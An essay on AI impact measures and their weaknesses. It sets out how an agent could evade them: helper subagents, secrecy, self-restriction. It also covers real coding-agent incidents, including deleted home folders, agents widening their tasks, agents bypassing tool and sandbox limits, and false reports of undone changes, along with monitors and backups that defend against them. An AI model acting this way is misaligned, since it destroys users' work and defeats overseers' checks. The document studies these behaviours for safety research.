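None of these experiments includes an agent with a cap on energy or entropy, and a published comparison is hard to find. The box world comes close by accident, since losing 1 point for each move is much like a penalty on energy use. Gallego gives task rewards of 45 for the direct route and 43 for the safe one, which means they take five and seven moves. A larger penalty per move would only make the direct route into the corner more attractive, and a cap of five moves would forbid the safe route while allowing the harmful one.

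SafeLife allows a rougher comparison, because a grid world has no heat to measure and steps are a crude substitute for energy. On the crowded levels, AUP took about 780 steps per game, compared with 472 for PPO, and did 63% as much damage. On the levels with spawners, it took 67% as many steps as PPO and did 39% as much damage. A limit on activity would not have singled out the more damaging agent in both cases.

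### Who decided what counted as damage?

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes a side-effect metric that works in many settings as challenging to define. In each of these tests, the experimenters avoided the problem by naming the damage in advance. AUP's scores in SafeLife, for example, count only green cells, so an agent that wiped out every yellow pattern could still get a perfect score. Wainwright and Eckersley warn against training agents on the benchmark's own measure, because the agents would learn to protect green cells in particular.

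Some of the damage may also have come from lack of skill. AUP agents sometimes learned their task faster than PPO agents, and the researchers suspect the penalty helped them learn. But Wainwright and Eckersley found that ordinary agents' damage fell by 30–50% early in training and then stopped falling even as their skill improved, so greater skill probably doesn't explain all of AUP's advantage.

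The agents were too weak to search for harmful plans that the measure would miss, and doing nothing was nearly always safe in their test environments. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that impact measures would have a lot of trouble in situations where an agent must make irreversible choices quickly.

The damage in these worlds also tended to change what the agent itself could do later. A crate pushed into a corner stays there, and a collapsed green pattern is hard to rebuild. None of the experiments includes a case where other people lose something important and the agent loses almost nothing, such as a robot that shuffles a library and remembers the new order, or one that swaps the labels on two bags of blood.

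## Can an agent satisfy these measures and still do serious harm?

A caretaker robot looks after a building with 200 flats. Carrying 200 keys slows it down, so it replaces the lock on every door with one that opens only with a master key, which it keeps. It can now enter each flat a little faster, but none of the residents can get in.

An entropy limit would allow the robot to change the locks, since this takes very little energy. Relative reachability would allow it too, because the robot can still bring about every state it could before, including those with the residents at home, by opening the doors for them. AUP would penalize the robot slightly. Suppose each auxiliary goal is to get into a particular flat, which used to take the robot three steps and now takes two. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, its attainable utility rises from 0.73 to 0.81, and with λ at 0.67 it loses about 0.07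 points. But this penalty is for the robot's faster access, and it would be the same if the robot had given every resident a copy of the key.

Rohin Shah, who helped design the method for inferring preferences from the state of a room, described this gap in a forum discussion with Turner. Turner judges impact by what people can still achieve, but an agent that keeps its own abilities steady has done nothing to guarantee that people keep theirs, because its goals differ from theirs. (If the goals were the same, nobody would need an impact measure.)

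Turner argues that agents cause catastrophes mainly by taking power in pursuit of their goals, so an agent that gains no power should leave everyone else about as capable as before. Krakovna was unconvinced, because a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war doesn't require anyone to take over the world. For example, an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory could let one escape and kill most people without gaining anything from their deaths.

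Turner also answered that people who notice harm may switch the agent off. Suppose locking out the residents raises the chance of a shutdown from 1% to 60%. An auxiliary goal that rewards the robot for staying on then loses about 60% of its value, so AUP penalizes the new locks after all, if the robot looks far enough ahead. This answer works better for the locks than for the two bags of blood, because a hospital might never find out who swapped the labels. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to keep its actions secret. Turner conceded that an agent could escape the penalty if it were extremely sure of keeping them secret, but thought this unlikely.

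Some harm takes away no options. One participant in an earlier discussion worried that an agent might cause extreme suffering, perhaps to extort something. Turner expected AUP to discourage extortion, because it usually brings power, but regarded temporary harm as a secondary concern. By that standard, AUP succeeds if people can recover from what the agent did. This is a reasonable aim for a measure designed to prevent extinction, but it leaves out much of what people would call a harmful side effect.

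A designer could instead base the penalty on the residents' abilities, which the new locks reduce. The agent would then need to know who the residents are, what they can do and what they might want to do. The measure would also have to ignore gains in ability, or the agent would incur a penalty for giving someone a useful key.

### A helper with fewer restrictions

AUP penalizes an agent for becoming more capable. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong describes how the agent can build a capable helper instead.

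In a simplified version of his example, a robot earns its reward by pressing a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, worth 1 point, which stands for some ability the designer doesn't want the robot to have. The robot starts eight steps from the red button, so with γ at 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the attainable utility is 0.9. The robot would incur a penalty of 0.47 there, compared with never having moved, so it takes a longer route.

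Now suppose the robot builds a second robot and sends it down the short route. The first robot is still eight steps from the red button, so its attainable utility is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero. The formula depends only on how well the first robot could reach the button, so the second robot's position makes no difference.

For this to work, the first robot has to give up control of the helper. If the helper took orders, the first robot could tell it to go south, the helper would reach the red button in one step, and the attainable utility would rise sharply.

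The penalty still constrains the helper somewhat. If the helper is going to press the red button, the first robot only has to wait, so the first robot's attainable utility rises and the penalty returns. But the penalty was meant to limit what an agent is able to do, and here it limits only what the helper does. This is much weaker protection against an agent that seeks power, because the helper can gain any amount of power if it doesn't use it in the few ways that the auxiliary goals reward.

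With the stepwise baseline, even the weaker ban may no longer apply. Once the helper exists, the first robot takes the null action forever. The penalty compares each action with the null action, so it is zero from then on, whatever the helper does. The first robot could be penalized only for the construction, and it avoids this by attaching the helper's legs last and programming it to stand still for its first two turns, so that throughout the construction the first robot could still have walked straight to the red button.

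Comparing predicted futures partly solves this problem. If the agent assumes it will do nothing after its next action, the helper can't distinguish the predicted future from the real one, because the agent does nothing in both. The prediction then includes the helper's effects on attainable utility.

Penalties for *losing* abilities are harder to evade with a helper. If the robot gives its only set of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button, and its attainable utility falls from 0.43 to zero. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine AUP much more than relative reachability, which was meant to keep options open, not to limit power. Naiff and Goel add that under relative reachability, a powerful enough agent can still do great damage while keeping all its own options.

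If the first robot can lock its steering so that it cannot turn towards the red button, it can take the short route itself without a penalty, so it doesn't need a second robot. An agent can lower any measure of what it could do later by restricting its own later actions. Naiff and Goel also point out that an agent could persuade a person to do the work.

How easily a real agent could do this is uncertain. Turner objected that releasing a helper would change the agent's attainable utility, raising it if the agent could take the helper over and lowering it if it couldn't. A critic replied that the helper could replace any resources it used and give anyone it hindered exactly enough help to offset the hindrance. Armstrong accepts that a long list of auxiliary goals would impose many such conditions at once. But the agent only needs a helper that reduces the penalty, and a more capable agent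 has more ways to build one.

### Can a designer rule out helpers?

A powerful helper is useful for almost any goal, and *tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* notes that it also tends to evade simpler restrictions, such as a cap on how much negentropy an AI uses. A ban on helpers would need a perfect definition of "helper", because an agent can exploit any imperfect one by building something that falls just outside it. In Armstrong's example, the helper could be a boulder that the robot sets rolling down the short route, and nobody can sensibly calculate what the boulder would have done if it had chosen to go south.

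Turner tried a different repair, making the agent's own task the only auxiliary goal. An agent usually seeks power to do better at its task, and it can't get better at the task without raising its measured ability at that task. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity.

Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to steel with fewer defects. He also wondered what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Krakovna objected that the penalty now works directly against the reward, so the agent might either do nothing or ignore the penalty, depending on how heavily the penalty is weighted. The AI in the virus laboratory would lose points for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at designing viruses,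 but it would not lose points for causing a pandemic.

Armstrong found that a helper could also get around this version. The agent programs the helper to wait one turn if it is finished on schedule, and to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. The helper then starts at the same time even if the agent rests for a turn, so continuing to build gives the agent no advantage over the null action, and the penalty is zero.

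In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi instead requires every program that the agent launches to inherit the agent's own rules. These rules are five weighted scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for a failure on any of the other four.

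The impact score adapts AUP to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. For a single step, the penalty is

(1/k) × Σᵢ |expected uᵢ before − expected uᵢ after|

Here k is the number of auxiliary goals and uᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the world satisfies goal i. Suppose there are ten goals, and one is for the two bags of blood to have the right labels. Swapping the labels changes that score from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 0.1. If none of the goals involves labels, the penalty is zero, both for the agent and for any helper that inherits the rules.

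Inheritance applies only to actions the designer recognizes as launching a program, so it doesn't cover the boulder or the persuaded person. An attacker could also overwrite a helper's rules. Nayebi proves that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave. Someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if a chosen program eventually stops, so the test would have to predict whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible. Testing an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

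### If another agent would have done it anyway

Two cleaning robots have to empty a hospital storeroom by evening, and each will do the whole job if the other stops. The room contains 1,000 tissue samples that researchers still need. Suppose losing them counts as a deviation of 40 points. Each robot compares throwing the samples out with doing nothing. If it does nothing, the other robot throws them out, so each robot calculates a penalty of zero and the samples are lost.

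Armstrong was the first to notice this problem. A single agent could also create it by building a backup that would take over if the agent stopped. The backup appears to change nothing at first, since the pair will do only what the agent would have done alone. On the next task, each can treat the other as its replacement, so neither incurs a penalty.

Turner hoped that a good measure would keep the combined effect of several agents within the sum of their individual budgets. In the storeroom, the combined effect would be 40 points even if both budgets were zero.

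Each robot could instead calculate its impact as though the other were switched off. It would then be penalised for removing the samples from the storeroom, because they would survive if it did nothing. But the same assumption allowed Armstrong and Levinstein's two AIs to hit their asteroid. If one robot has the key to the storeroom and the other has the trolley, neither can remove the samples alone, so both penalties are zero again.

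Comparing the world with one in which neither robot runs would catch both cases, but the designer has to decide which agents to group together. A hospital can list its own robots, but a trading company's agent might reason that a rival's agent would have made the same harmful deal. Including the rival in the group makes the company's agent responsible for what the rival does, which gives it a reason to interfere with the rival.

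### "Kill all humans, then shut down"

In the discussion of *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, one commenter suggested that the action that minimizes change is probably to "kill all humans, then shut down". Surviving humans would cause more change, and less predictable change, than any of the agent's other actions would.

Whether this is true depends on the baseline. If "change" means how much the world changes from now on, a planet without people may well change less. But if it means the difference from what would have happened without the agent, then killing eight billion people who would have gone on farming, building and travelling is an enormous change. The commenter agreed that any sensible measure has to compare the world with what would have happened without the agent, and thought that only other agents' own evaluations could measure the difference.

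Turner considered "amount of change to the world" a misleading description of impact, and instead judged impact by how much an event changes the ability to achieve goals. Killing everyone leaves nobody able to achieve any goal, so its impact by this standard is about as large as possible, even if little happens on the planet afterwards.

AUP would penalize the shutdown, because an agent that has switched itself off can't achieve any goal. The killing would affect the score only by changing the agent's own abilities. These would probably increase, since nobody would be left to stop it, and AUP would penalize that increase. Relative reachability ignores gains, but it would penalize the loss of every state with living people in it, provided that the designer's list includes those states. Both measures may therefore penalize this plan, but for reasons that have little to do with why it is terrible.

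### Does a measure have to include human values?

Turner originally wanted impact measures to contain no information about human values. An impact measure is partly a precaution in case teaching an agent those values fails. If the measure depended on the same teaching, both could fail together.

Shah replied with his own requirement, that the measure alone should rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct and still allow most of what people already use AI for. He doubted that any measure could do this without including some information about values. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, would have been a catastrophe if people had cared enormously about being better than machines at the game. A measure that doesn't take values into account would give AlphaGo the same score in that world as in this one.

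Turner answered that an agent can beat people at Go and still leave them able to win again, even if only by switching it off. Real catastrophes destroy the ability to pursue many goals, and a single event rarely makes people's goals permanently impossible. That seems true of Go, but another participant suggested a harder case, the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering.

Shah also showed that a penalty can easily make an agent safe but useless. Suppose a task is worth at most 1 point, and every action except the null action carries a penalty of 2. The agent will never do anything, so it will never cause a catastrophe, and the penalty contains no human values. Shah believes, but does not claim to have proved, that the difficulty is making a measure objective, safe and useful at the same time.

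The constant penalty is a crude example of what Yudkowsky hoped for, a simple "impact on everything" that always exceeds the impact on what people value. It fails because it flags every action, including harmless ones. A better bound would have to be tight enough to permit useful work, and the caretaker's locks suggest why this is hard. Fitting them is almost the same physical act whether or not the residents get keys. A measure that doesn't distinguish the two cases must either forbid a harmless repair or allow 200 people to lose their homes. A measure could include who can open the doors, but the designer would first have to decide that the residents' access matters.

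Krakovna, who shares Shah's doubt, said on AXRP (2021) that she expected human values to enter the measure mainly through the agent's description of the world. A household robot that has learned its job from people will probably have learned to recognize vases and doors, so the designer could define the measure using those concepts instead of molecules.

Teaching an agent which effects people consider large may be easier than teaching it everything they value. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about how large an effect is than about whether it is good. Their example is that Gandhi and Hitler would both have said the invasion of Poland had a large effect. Where people disagree, the agent could use the highest estimate, so if one resident rates the loss of a tree at 2 and another at 9, it would use 9. The measure can also be inaccurate about huge effects, as long as it rates them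 high enough that the agent avoids them.

Using the highest estimate makes sense for two residents but less so for a city, where somebody will object strongly to almost anything. Still, the argument supports Krakovna's view that such a measure needs far less than a complete account of human values.

When Krakovna was asked how her research might do harm, her first answer was that it could create a false sense of security. A designer might see an impact measure work in tests, leave out other safeguards, and then deploy an agent that finds a way around the measure.

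### Losing control gradually

Turner asked critics for a terrible scenario that an objective measure would score as low impact. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered with one that contains no single disastrous action. In his scenario, increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated. People understand less and less of it and have to rely on AI to get anything done, until they can no longer choose their own future. Christiano thought the world was more likely to go wrong over months or years than all at once.

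Christiano also questioned what "low impact" would mean for an AI whose job is to help people manage such a world. Negotiating agreements, improving institutions and shaping policy all have large effects when they work as intended, and he could not see in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones.

Suppose a ministry hands over 2% of its remaining decisions to AI agents every month. Officials approve each transfer and could reverse it, so a stepwise comparison shows only a small change each time. After five years, they make 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, of the decisions they used to make. By then they may no longer have the staff or the knowledge to take back the rest.

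Turner replied that if each agent could change the world only slightly in any direction, the whole process would at least slow down. Low-impact agents might also answer technical questions that help researchers solve the remaining safety problems. Christiano thought limiting impact is most useful when people could transform the world with AI, have all decided not to, and mainly fear doing so by accident. He considered that situation quite unlikely.

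Nayebi models gradual loss of control as a meter that runs from 0, where people have full control, to 1, where they have none. Every action except shutdown raises the meter by an amount the designer has assigned to that action, plus or minus some random noise. The agent may not take an action that is expected to raise the meter more than the null action would. In principle, this would stop the ministry's agents from taking on more decisions, but only if the designer had already recognized each transfer of a decision as a loss of control.

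The guarantee is also weak. If the agent breaks none of its rules for T rounds, the chance that the meter ever passes a level λ (here a level of lost control, not AUP's weight) is at most

e^(−λ² / 2T)

For a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds, this comes to 99.6%, so people could still lose almost all control almost every time without contradicting the theorem.

Nayebi proves separately that an agent can obey every rule about correction and shutdown and still leave people worse off on average. The guarantee that people benefit therefore depends on an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its plan is expected to be worse for people than shutting it down. In Christiano's scenario, people no longer understand enough to judge which is worse.

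## What damage do today's AI agents do at almost no physical cost, and what reduces it?

The caretaker robot and the shuffled library are invented, but AI agents already destroy valuable things on real computers. A coding agent is a language model that can change a programmer's files and run commands. A computer-use agent opens programs and clicks buttons on the screen as a person would. Either can delete years of someone's work with a command that uses hardly any energy.

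### A missing home folder

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026. The next day Matt Shumer, an AI investor, had one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, working on his Mac in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that gives the model a lot of independence. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a helper agent that was reviewing the work reportedly ran this command during a cleanup:

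rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox

The first part of the command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The rest is the address of Shumer's home folder, where a Mac keeps nearly all of a user's own files. Shumer stopped the command, but most of the files were already deleted.

The command is 25 characters long. Deleting a file usually removes little more than the record of where it is stored, so it takes even less energy than overwriting a disk.

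Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the cause in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on July 16. Programs use a setting called $HOME to find the home folder. The model tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder, but made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the home folder instead. This happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox (a limit on which files the agent can touch) and no auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run.

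Developers had also reported that the model deleted entire production databases, the live records that a business runs on. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, steering more users towards safer permission settings, and adding further safeguards. Sottiaux accepted that the deletions were undesirable even when a user had deliberately turned the protections off.

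A penalty on impact might not have saved Shumer's files, because it would have depended on the agent's prediction of what its command would do. Sottiaux's explanation suggests that the agent expected to delete a temporary folder. The penalty would then have been close to zero, even under a measure that heavily penalized deleting a home folder. The grid-world agents that did best had a perfect simulator, so they could not make this kind of mistake.

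### Two collections of accidents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe flaws with no demonstrated damage. Its damage figures include only the first two groups and leave out reports that lack the relevant detail.

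In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. It affected system files in 15% of the reports, the user's other files in 14%, and passwords or other secrets in 13%. The damage was permanent in 40% of cases and took the user substantial effort to repair in another 29%.

In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognized the harm and apologized, and in the other 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. The 68% figure is a problem for any safeguard that depends on the agent's own estimate of its effects, because an agent can't count damage it hasn't noticed.

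In one report that closely resembles Shumer's, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", which the command line treats as shorthand for the home folder, so it deleted that folder instead. In other cases the command did what the agent intended, but the agent had gone beyond its task. Someone asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Zhong and colleagues found 50 reports in which the model widened its task in similar ways.

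*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) documents 547 safety failures in ordinary use. Three language models narrowed 16,586 user-posted issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to 789, which people then read to confirm the 547 failures. They rated 326 of the failures high or critical. Data loss occurred in 170, and 134 involved irreversible commands that nobody had authorized. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which was 23 days of work.

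More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup, which require the agent to change things. One developer told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had undone the change.

Another agent set up a $375-a-month database for a tiny dataset, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. An energy limit might have flagged the database, since oversized servers use more power, but not the deleted code.

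Al Hasan and Biswas also gathered 185 papers on the safety of code-writing models, and none dealt with destructive operations. Researchers had already spent years studying side effects, such as an agent breaking a vase, but in a separate literature.

Neither collection shows how often agents cause damage, because people report disasters but rarely report uneventful cleanups. The two collections probably share some incidents, because 205 of Zhong and colleagues' reports came from GitHub as well.

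### Requests to tidy up

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for cases in which a computer-use agent deliberately does something unsafe because it has misread what the user wants. They leave out slips like the one with $HOME.

Researchers began with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a standard test for computer-use agents. With the original wording, five runs of each task caused no harm. Language models then reworded the requests to make harm more likely while keeping them realistic and innocent, revising each one for up to ten rounds until the agent did something unsafe. Claude 4.5 Haiku eventually did so for 72.5% of the reworded requests about the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications.

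About one request in ten led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical. People who checked a sample of the judge's positive findings agreed with 79.5% of them.

These percentages measure how easily a determined search finds a bad wording, so they are a poor guide to daily use. The recurring patterns among the wordings are more informative. In one, a vague request to clean up led the agent to delete far more than the user meant. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably fall back on principles such as preserving data when the user doesn't state a request's limits.

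The problem affects more than one model. The researchers tried each of 117 human-verified wordings three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the wordings caused harm at least once.

Teaching an agent what people want preserved should help it avoid misreading vague requests, but it can't do much to prevent slips, such as a wrong path in a command that was supposed to leave the home folder alone.

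### Rewarding a model for leaving edits alone

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives "clean the folder" as an example of a simple instruction that can hide a dangerous operation. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. Suppose a user corrects a price in a file that the agent is rewriting. The file no longer matches the agent's version, and the quickest way for the agent to continue may be to discard the correction.

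OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the Codex model for finishing without reverting them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next version, along with new instructions to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

This is object-level preservation learned from examples, with the user's edits as the protected objects. Withholding the reward works much like applying a penalty of β for reverting an edit. But the reward exists only during training, so once OpenAI releases the model, nothing calculates a penalty and the user depends on the behavior the model learned.

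OpenAI tested whether its models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76. If the score is the share of cases a model handled correctly, GPT-5.2-Codex still failed nearly one in four. The models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the scores how much the reward contributed to the rise.

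The training examples also determine what the model learns to protect. A model that has practiced leaving a colleague's edits alone may treat other files with the same care, but this can't be assumed.

### Scores for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor in simulated workplaces that include email, web browsing and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions are complicated, but every task can be completed safely. In some runs, the model also has a confirmation policy that specifies when to stop and get the user's approval.

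| Share of runs with | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only a little, because Astra already did well without it. The zeros are somewhat suspect, however, because Sol, which took no destructive actions in this test when given the policy, is the model that deleted users' files in July. The test used office software, and a good score there may be weak evidence of how a model behaves on a command line with full access to the computer.

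In a second test, closer to coding, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next stretch of work, while another model simulated the results of its commands. An automatic monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. On tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

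OpenAI attributes much of the remaining trouble in coding to models that are too eager to finish the task and treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Under whitelisting, an agent may take only the actions it has been explicitly permitted to take.

Later models have not improved consistently. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). In November it released a newer model, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 behaves better than most earlier Claude models but "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions".

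Neither company can therefore rely on training alone. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra outside the company, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitor examines the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or stop an agent that makes destructive changes nobody requested. The monitor has to act quickly because a deletion can finish in seconds. Shumer was watching and intervened but still lost most of the folder.

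### Restricted folders

Codex's sandbox normally lets the agent edit files only in the current project and turns off its network access. This limits what the agent can affect without measuring the impact of its actions. With the sandbox on, the July command could have deleted the project but nothing else in the home folder.

In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 29% of the reports concern harm to system files or to the user's other files. A limit on edits is well suited to preventing this harm, but it can't do much to protect the project itself, since an agent that isn't allowed to change the project is useless for coding.

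Restrictions also interfere with legitimate work. Sandboxes have blocked software tests and builds, and the agent then asks for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, some users turn the protection off. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had approved actions automatically. Yudkowsky's requirement that a measure must not raise too many false alarms seems to matter in practice, because a user who is tired of them can set the penalty to zero.

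Blocking particular commands has the same weakness as any list of forbidden effects. If a designer blocks "rm", the agent can still delete the file with "unlink" or a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which an agent bypassed a restriction on its built-in tools by using the command line. Many of these agents were probably just looking for another way to finish the job.

A written limit can help a lot, though it is weaker than an enforced one. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An agent with no network connection could not have attacked those targets.

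### Undo and backups

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts the agent's changes. Meanwhile, the agent works as usual and sees its own changes. After each command, the system shows the agent which files it created, changed or deleted, and the agent can undo changes back to an earlier point.

The test of YoloFS used eleven tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in ten of them. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for any. In one task, a tool that should only check code for errors deleted two files. The agent judged this unusual for such a tool and undid the deletion.

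The agent accepted the damage in the other three tasks because the changes looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal practice. The user could still recover the original, but only if they spotted the deletion when reviewing the changes. Users who already approve everything may miss it. YoloFS does interrupt users less, averaging 0.4 requests per routine task compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate.

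These projects had only 10 to 41 lines, so a missing file was easy to notice. Still, the approach has an advantage over a penalty on predicted impact. YoloFS records a command's actual effects before they become permanent, so it doesn't rely on the agent to predict them correctly. The July mistake would have appeared as a long list of deleted files.

YoloFS also avoids the interference that a starting-state baseline can cause, because it undoes only the agent's changes. Restoring a whole disk to its state at nine in the morning would erase the user's own work since then along with the agent's mistakes.

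An ordinary backup is cruder but protects against much the same losses, and Techzine recommends a robust one to anyone who gives an agent broad permissions. The backup must be somewhere the agent cannot reach. Programmers often rely on Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, but Git keeps its history in a folder that an agent can delete. It also does not record files outside the project or any that the user has set it to skip.

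None of this helps once an effect has left the computer. An agent can't unread a password or unsend an email, and a local undo doesn't restore a database on someone else's server. YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a file that contains secrets.

### Which of these methods come from impact measures?

Most of these safeguards only resemble impact measures. Backups and restricted folders are ordinary computer engineering and are much older than impact measures. Zhong and colleagues present YoloFS as an improvement on version control and earlier filesystems. OpenAI describes its reward for preserving edits as safety training and gives no formula for impact. Its confirmation policy resembles the method in which an agent asks which features it may change, but in that method the agent works out which question is worth asking, while OpenAI's policy specifies in advance when the model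 must ask.

The most similar approach is the labelling scheme in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, which acknowledges relative reachability but borrows its labels from compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. A tool is "pure" if it only calculates, "read" if it looks something up, "write" if it makes a change that someone can correct, and "destructive" if it makes a change that nobody can take back. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it. The agent must propose any destructive action and wait for confirmation.

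A program can check this rule by replaying the agent's tool calls, with no human judge. Before training, one small model made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation in the main test. Training reduced such actions with familiar tools, but the model had partly tied the habit of asking to those tools' names and lost much of it with new tools.

The scheme uses a label that someone assigns to each tool once, rather than calculating reachability. A tool for deleting folders therefore has the same label whether the folder is temporary or holds all of a person's files. Relative reachability could penalize those two deletions very differently, but only if the agent knew which folder it was about to delete.
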